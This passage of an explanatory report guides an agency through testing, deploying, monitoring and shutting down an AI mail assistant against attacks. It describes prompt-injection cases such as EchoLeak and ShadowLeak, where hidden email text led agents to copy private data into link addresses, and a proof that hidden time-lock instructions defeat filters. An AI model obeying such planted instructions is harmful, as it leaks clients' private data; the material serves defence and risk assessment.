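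In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show that filters that block harmful prompts can fail. Their proof hides an instruction in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic method of hiding a message so that anyone can recover it, but only after a set amount of computing. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. They also show that a filter on the output can fail, even if it has more computing power than the model.

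These results assume that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that the prompt filter is much faster than the model, and that the filter can't see the model's internal workings. They show only that some models defeat every such filter, and Ball and colleagues constructed the model in their proof for this purpose. They admit that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that attacks which once seemed artificial have later caused real losses. Anthropic's probe falls partly outside the proof because it reads the model's internal values. This is a reason to prefer such a filter to one that sees only the text, though it doesn't make the probe safe.

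All these arguments concern whether a model or filter can recognise or resist every malicious instruction. The program that fetches case files doesn't need to do either. It compares an account number with a file number, and the result is the same whether or not the message contains an attack. Ordinary code can therefore achieve Willison's 100 per cent for some harms, but not for harms that consist of words, such as a false statement in a reply, because the assistant has to be able to write replies.

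### What the agency should choose

The agency should first restrict the assistant's permissions so that it can open only the enquirer's own file. The ten messages that get past the filter could then no longer be used to retrieve anyone else's. Next, it should require staff to confirm changes of address and other irreversible actions. The filter is worth adding after that, mainly to reduce the number of attacks and alert staff to attempts. David C makes a similar point about logs, since an attacker usually has to refine his method and his failed attempts may give him away.

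The agency should also choose a well-trained model, but it should not rely on the provider's figures when disclosing a woman's address would put her in danger. If the assistant needs such wide access that no sensible limit is possible, a person should do that part of the work.

| Defence | Threat it suits | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of a classifier | Evasion by small changes | Ordinary accuracy, and several times the computing for training | Larger or different changes |
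| Training a language model on attacks | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Repeated training, and perhaps refusals of harmless tasks | New attacks |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Jailbreaks on known subjects, and unsophisticated injections | False alarms (498 a year in the example) and staff time | Attackers who adapt their wording |
| Fewer permissions | Theft of data and unauthorised actions through prompt injection | Tasks that need wider access | Misuse of the access that remains, including stolen accounts |
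| Separating instructions from outside content | Prompt injection that changes an agent's plan | 13 to 22 percentage points of task success in one set of tests | False information, and messages between agents |
| Human confirmation | Actions that nobody can reverse | Staff time | Tired or misled reviewers |
| Differential privacy | Membership inference and extraction | Accuracy, especially on rare facts | Files the system can open while it works |

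## Deciding whether the evidence is enough and keeping it current

The head of the agency now has a measured attack success rate and a choice of defences, and must decide whether to put the assistant into service. Laws and ethics principles set only a standard of "appropriate" resilience, so the agency has to work out how much is enough.

### Setting the criteria before the tests

The agency should set the acceptable rate before anyone runs a test, because people who want the assistant in service will be tempted to accept whatever rate the test measures. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre advises organisations to first set a general tolerance for risk, based on how likely and how serious harm to people is, and then compare each system with it. The assessment should also cover the consequences of not using the system, such as slower replies to clients in difficulty.

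The agency can also compare the assistant with its existing process. Where no exact specification exists, the Digital Transformation Agency suggests testing an AI system against manual processing or an earlier system. The agency should compare the likely harm as well as the number of leaks. Suppose caseworkers who answer by hand send three files a year to the wrong person, while the assistant leaks two to attackers. The assistant's leaks may still do more harm, because a misaddressed letter usually reaches someone with no interest in it, while an attacker wanted the file.

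What the tests have to show depends on how many failures a year the agency will tolerate. The limits in this table are invented, and each row assumes that all 200 hostile messages a year aim at that harm. The last column gives the number of consecutive test attacks that would have to fail to support the limit with 95 per cent confidence.

| Harm | Most the agency will accept | Highest success rate per message | Failed attacks needed |
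|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted computing time | 40 times a year | 20% | 14 |
| False notice sent to a client | Once a year | 0.5% | About 600 |
| Case file sent to a stranger | Once in 20 years | 0.025% | About 12,000 |

A program could make 12,000 attempts, but even if they all failed, that would not prove the rate is that low, because attackers don't choose their messages at random. For the worst harm, a low success rate is therefore not enough evidence. The agency should require ordinary code that limits the assistant to the enquirer's own file, have testers attack that code, and fail the system if they open another client's file even once.

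### The yearly risk

Without that restriction, the agency has to rely on the model and the filter. With 200 attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, it can expect two leaks a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

A filter that catches 95 per cent of hostile messages lets ten through a year. If the model fails on 1 per cent of those, the expected number of leaks falls to 0.1 a year, or one in ten years. This holds only if the filter and the model fail independently. If the filter misses every message that the model fails on, the agency can still expect two leaks a year.

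The number of leaks can rise further if attackers adapt. Someone who knows about both defences will write messages to defeat both, and the 1 per cent measured on older messages then no longer applies. If all ten messages that pass the filter also deceive the model, there will be ten leaks, and there could be more if attackers also learn to get more messages past the filter.

| Arrangement | Expected leaks a year | Chance of at least one |
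|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2 | 87% |
| Filter, with independent failures | 0.1 | 10% |
| Filter that misses every message the model obeys | 2 | 87% |
| Filter, with ten messages written to defeat both | 10 | 100% |
| No filter, but staff stop nine in ten bad drafts | 0.2 | 18% |

These figures are imprecise. If the 1 per cent came from three successes in 300 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 per cent, or between 0.4 and 5.8 leaks a year. The figure of 200 hostile messages is also a guess.

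Leaks may also come in clusters. Suppose nobody knows a working method in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth one circulates and 20 messages succeed. The average is still two leaks a year, but the chance of a leak in any one year is 10 per cent rather than 87 per cent. An agency that planned for two leaks a year would be unprepared for 20 in a month, so it should ask how quickly it could notice the first and stop the rest.

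### If the assistant can only draft

The risk is lower if the assistant writes drafts and a member of staff sends them. A successful attack would put Ms Lee's file into a draft addressed to a stranger, and the reviewer would have a chance to notice. If reviewers stop nine in ten such drafts, the expected leaks fall from two a year to 0.2, which is still four times the agency's limit of one leak every 20 years. At two minutes a draft, the reviews would take about 1,670 hours a year, roughly one full-time job.

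Reviewers may also catch fewer than nine in ten bad drafts. At this rate of attack, a bad draft would appear about once every six months, among some 25,000 good ones, and reviewers may well have stopped looking for one by then. The agency can measure the catch rate by occasionally inserting test drafts that would send a fictitious client's file to the wrong person and counting how many the reviewers catch.

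Data can also leave the system before anyone presses "send". In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and documents. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) explains the general pattern, which he had already seen in a dozen products. Planted instructions make the assistant find private data and write it into the address of a web link, which sends the data to the attacker's server when somebody clicks. EchoLeak required no action by the user, according to SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. If the agency's drafting screen loads pictures or links from the web, an attacker might use them in the same way. The agency should show drafts as plain text and block connections to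 outside addresses.

On these figures, the agency should refuse an assistant that can open every file and send its own replies, with or without the filter. A drafting assistant with the same access also exceeds the limit, though it might be acceptable for agency work that involves no sensitive files. If ordinary code restricts the assistant to the enquirer's own file, protecting other people's files no longer depends on an alert reviewer. Staff can then review only the replies that could do serious harm if wrong, and the assistant can answer questions about office hours by itself.

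### Stating and accepting the residual risk

The restricted assistant still leaves some risk, and the agency should describe it in words a client would understand. Someone who knows a client's password can get her file. A planted letter may cause a false statement in a reply, perhaps once a year. The description should include the assumptions behind the figures, such as the number of hostile messages and the version of the model, so that readers know when the figures no longer apply.

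The head of the agency should sign it, not the manager who will get credit for launching the assistant. The signatory needs the authority to refuse. Clients bear the risk without signing anything, so the agency should consult some of them, or people who work with them, before it sets the limits. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre advises organisations to consult people in this way for each system and to include vulnerable groups. A women's refuge might explain that a reply sent to a client's old address is as dangerous as a leaked file, which a security tester may not know.

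The same document should state what would stop deployment. For the agency, reasonable conditions would be that a tester opens another client's file, the provider will not identify the version of its model, or nobody on duty can switch the assistant off. The Centre also recommends deciding in advance what would justify shutting down a deployed system and who would oversee the shutdown. If these conditions were not written down, the agency would have to argue about them on the day of an attack, when some managers would already have reasons to keep the assistant running.

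### What an assessor should find in the file

An assessor who did not take part in the testing should be able to follow the decision from the documents. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre suggests a register that records each system's purpose, components, origin and updates, along with its acceptance criteria, test results, risk treatment plan and review dates. The register is a good basis, but it covers AI systems in general, and evidence about attacks needs more detail.

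| What the file should contain | Sign of weak evidence |
|---|---|
| A threat model for every route by which outside content enters | It mentions only "hackers" and leaves out people who know the client |
| The versions of the model, instructions, filter, tools and permissions | No version, or tests of the model without the agency's own software |
| Acceptance criteria with a date | The date is later than the tests |
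| The attacks, and what the testers knew about the defences | A fixed collection of old attacks, with none adapted to the filter |
| Success rates, number of attempts and method of grading | A percentage with no number of attempts |
| Weaknesses, repairs and repeat tests | No successful attack at any stage |
| The residual risk and the name of the person who accepted it | The words "low risk", signed by the supplier or by nobody |
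| Plans for monitoring, retesting and shutdown | Only a date for the next yearly review |

If an evidence file records no successful attacks, it is more likely that the testers had too little time or skill, or that somebody left out the early results, than that the system is very secure.

The file should also include the testers' instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that the kind of harm named in the instructions affected the findings about as much as the choice of target model did. It calls a success rate without its instructions "uninterpretable" and adds that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms its instructions never covered. If the agency asked its testers only to steal files, their failure is not evidence about false notices.

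The assessor can check the file against the system in an afternoon by asking staff to rerun two recorded attacks, one that worked before a repair and one that never worked. If the staff can't reproduce these tests, they won't be able to repeat them after the next update.

### What providers disclose

Some of this information has to come from the provider, and much of it is not public. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for information about 30 widely used agents that was public as of 31 December 2025. They asked eight safety questions about each agent and found no answer to 135 of the 240. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a system card for the agent itself (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use). For the others, a buyer could at best read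 about the underlying model on its own, without the tools that make a deceived agent dangerous.

The gaps were largest for the business products that an agency would be most likely to buy. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 66 per cent of the safety questions about these products, compared with 44 per cent for chat products. HubSpot, for example, discloses that an outside firm ran penetration tests on its agents, but not the methods or results, so a buyer cannot tell whether the tests included any planted instructions. The companies behind these products also tend to offer safeguards as optional modules that customers set up themselves, so an agency may be responsible for a defence it assumed was already on.

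A provider may have run tests without making them public. Staufer and colleagues read documents and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries in the index, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The index is nearly a year old, and some providers have since published more, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra.

Other studies found similar gaps in what developers publish about models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. Technical subjects appeared in more than 90 per cent of them, but subjects critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and include little about their methods. A deployer should therefore not treat a statement that a model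 was "independently tested" as a test result.

The agency can ask for more than the provider publishes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) includes three questions that a buyer could reuse: which defences against adversarial attacks the developer applies in its own products, which ones it provides or recommends to companies that build on its model, and whether business customers get extra ones. Comparing the first two answers should show which protections the agency would have to replace. The agency should also ask for test methods, results, known limitations and outside audit findings, and the contract should require the provider to announce model changes in advance.

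If the provider refuses, the agency can test the product itself or choose another one. It can also design the system as if any outsider could deceive the model. This makes the assistant somewhat less useful, but the agency then depends much less on the provider's answers.

### What the incident record shows

A minister might reasonably ask why the agency should go to this trouble if so few attacks on AI have hurt anyone. Tuovinen and Halunen searched in November 2023 and found only six events that met all their criteria, which included demonstrable harm. Most of the 27 partial matches were demonstrations by people who meant no harm, and another eight entries had too little detail to judge. The count may really be five, because one of the six, the attack on PyTorch, was conventional.

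Tuovinen and Halunen suggest that they may have missed attacks because some went unreported, their search had gaps, or some reports never reached the databases. Two of the six databases they searched cover cyber-attacks in general, and neither produced a match, perhaps because security specialists do not always record AI weaknesses as vulnerabilities. Their count of six successful attacks also does not show how often criminals succeed, because it does not include failed attempts.

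EchoLeak is a more recent case. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both ratings describe what an attacker could do and how easily, not how often anyone had done it. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected. In the public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an assessment by the US cyber security agency CISA lists no exploitation. By Tuovinen and Halunen's criteria, EchoLeak would be at most a partial match.

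The absence of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody used the flaw. CISA made its assessment only three days after publication. Aim Security had reported the flaw in January 2025, about five months before Microsoft's repair became public, and anyone else who discovered it in that time could have used it. The attack needed only an email and the assistant's ordinary ability to search, so a victim might not have noticed it.

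A second demonstration, ShadowLeak, would have been even harder to notice. Researchers sent a crafted email to an account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Hidden text told the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox, add it to a web address on the attacker's site, and visit that address. They reported success every time in repeated controlled tests. The request to the attacker's site came from the service rather than the victim's computer, so the victim's security software might have had no trace of it.

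Staufer and colleagues list known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of their 30 agents, but that figure includes researchers' warnings as well as attacks. These cases are good evidence that serious flaws reach widely used products and that outsiders can find them, but not that anyone suffered harm. The agency should use them to choose its tests, and use its own records, once it has some, to estimate how often attackers try.

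### Whether real attackers use simpler means

Some researchers think the incident record is short because the attacks in academic papers are unattractive to criminals. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that came from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords). In July 2022 the model gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found evasion techniques that criminals had used for decades.

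Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose whichever working method takes the least effort and expense, and that using gradients requires skill, time and usually a copy of the model. In most products, the model is also only one layer. Facebook's spam detection, for example, had several layers that each combined machine learning with other techniques. The first layers were meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team used only 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit their solution, so an attack that uses few queries can still take a lot of human work. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to account for that work. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge,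 because such attackers are more common.

Later work supports parts of this argument. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks reported to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time were less effective against commercial cloud services than the research papers suggested. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers can rarely see or query the programs that search network traffic for intruders. They are more likely to make simple changes blindly, so expensive defences against gradient-based attacks bring little benefit there. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks, mostly from MITRE's ATLAS, and found that some were academic exercises without malice and that others would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted. It recommends reducing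 the risk in ways other than making the model robust.

However, the phishing evidence leaves out the most successful attacks, because the 9,000 pages were those about which the detector was uncertain. A page that fooled it completely would have been confidently labelled "harmless" and excluded. It would also be hard to tell from a finished page whether its maker had used gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues admit of their title's claim, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

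Attackers can find adversarial inputs without calculating gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes to a malicious file, keep those that help, and repeat. This takes more attempts but exploits the same weakness. Testing with gradients is therefore still useful, because it can quickly reveal a weakness that an attacker might take longer to find.

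The economic argument leads to a different conclusion for language models. Apruzzese and colleagues presented their work in February 2023, before many organisations had connected such models to their email. An outsider can attack the agency's assistant just by writing it a message, which requires no copy of the model, no mathematics and almost no money. In one of Tuovinen and Halunen's six incidents, Twitter users hijacked a bot called remoteli.io by writing instructions to it. If attackers prefer the cheapest method, prompt injection should worry the agency more than gradient-based attacks do. The agency should also test methods that need no AI, such as phoning a caseworker and claiming to be Ms Lee.

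### Monitoring and retesting

The head signs off on one version of the system and one estimate of the number of attackers, and both will change. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* requires Australian Government agencies to test AI systems periodically after deployment, monitor inputs and outputs for misuse and disclosure of sensitive information, and make sure operators understand when, why and how to intervene. For AI agents, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) adds that people should be able to watch a system in real time and pause or stop it.

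The agency should count the messages its filter blocks and the attempts to open a file that doesn't belong to the enquirer. Ordinary code refuses those attempts, but each one is a strong warning because an honest enquiry should rarely cause one. If hostile messages rose from four a week to 20, a success rate of 0.5 per cent would mean about five false notices a year instead of one, and the agency would exceed its limit without any change to the system.

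Logs should record what the assistant did, such as which file it opened and where it sent the reply. The Digital Transformation Agency also recommends logs of an agent's reasoning that people can review. These may help explain a failure, but if an attacker has deceived the model, its logged reasoning may not match what it did. ShadowLeak is a reason to ask the provider for logs too, because an attack that runs on the provider's computers may leave no trace on the deploying agency's network.

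The National Artificial Intelligence Centre advises reassessing risks regularly, and also after a significant change or when new risks appear. For the assistant, reasons to reassess would include a new model, filter, tool or source of documents, new instructions, and a newly published attack on a similar product. If the agency let the assistant book appointments, it would need a new threat model, new attacks and a new signature. The 600 failed attempts to cause a false notice would not show whether an attacker could use the calendar to cancel somebody's hearing or learn when she will visit the office. After a small update to the model, the agency could rerun its old attacks overnight and do more only if the results had changed.

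Some providers may update a model without telling customers. Where the contract allows, the agency should stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one. It can also send the same 50 test messages every morning and compare the replies. This might show that the model had changed, though it would not find a new weakness.

### When an attack succeeds

Suppose the assistant sends Ms Lee's new address to her former husband, who had learned her password. Staff should call her before investigating the model, because he could reach her that day. They should also stop the assistant from sending replies, preserve the logs and search for similar messages.

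The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 39* requires agencies to give each incident a severity level, look for its root cause, and take corrective and preventive action. Here the cause is the stolen password. Retraining the model would not help, but a second identity check before the assistant discloses an address might. The agency should repeat its tests before restarting the assistant.

The agency may also have to report the leak under Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme. If the model or the provider's software contributed, the provider needs to know, since other customers' systems may have the same weakness. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre also considers it good practice to report near misses. If more organisations did, researchers would have better evidence of how often people attack AI systems than they can get from searching news reports.

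The agency must also be able to switch the assistant off in practice. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents they studied, and on some business platforms the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. The agency should rehearse a shutdown before launch and keep another way of answering its mail. It receives 50,000 messages a year, or about 200 each working day. At five minutes each, answering them would take staff almost 17 hours, more than two people can work in a day. If no remaining staff can do this work, the head of the agency will find it hard to switch the assistant off, even when an attack has met the written conditions for doing so.
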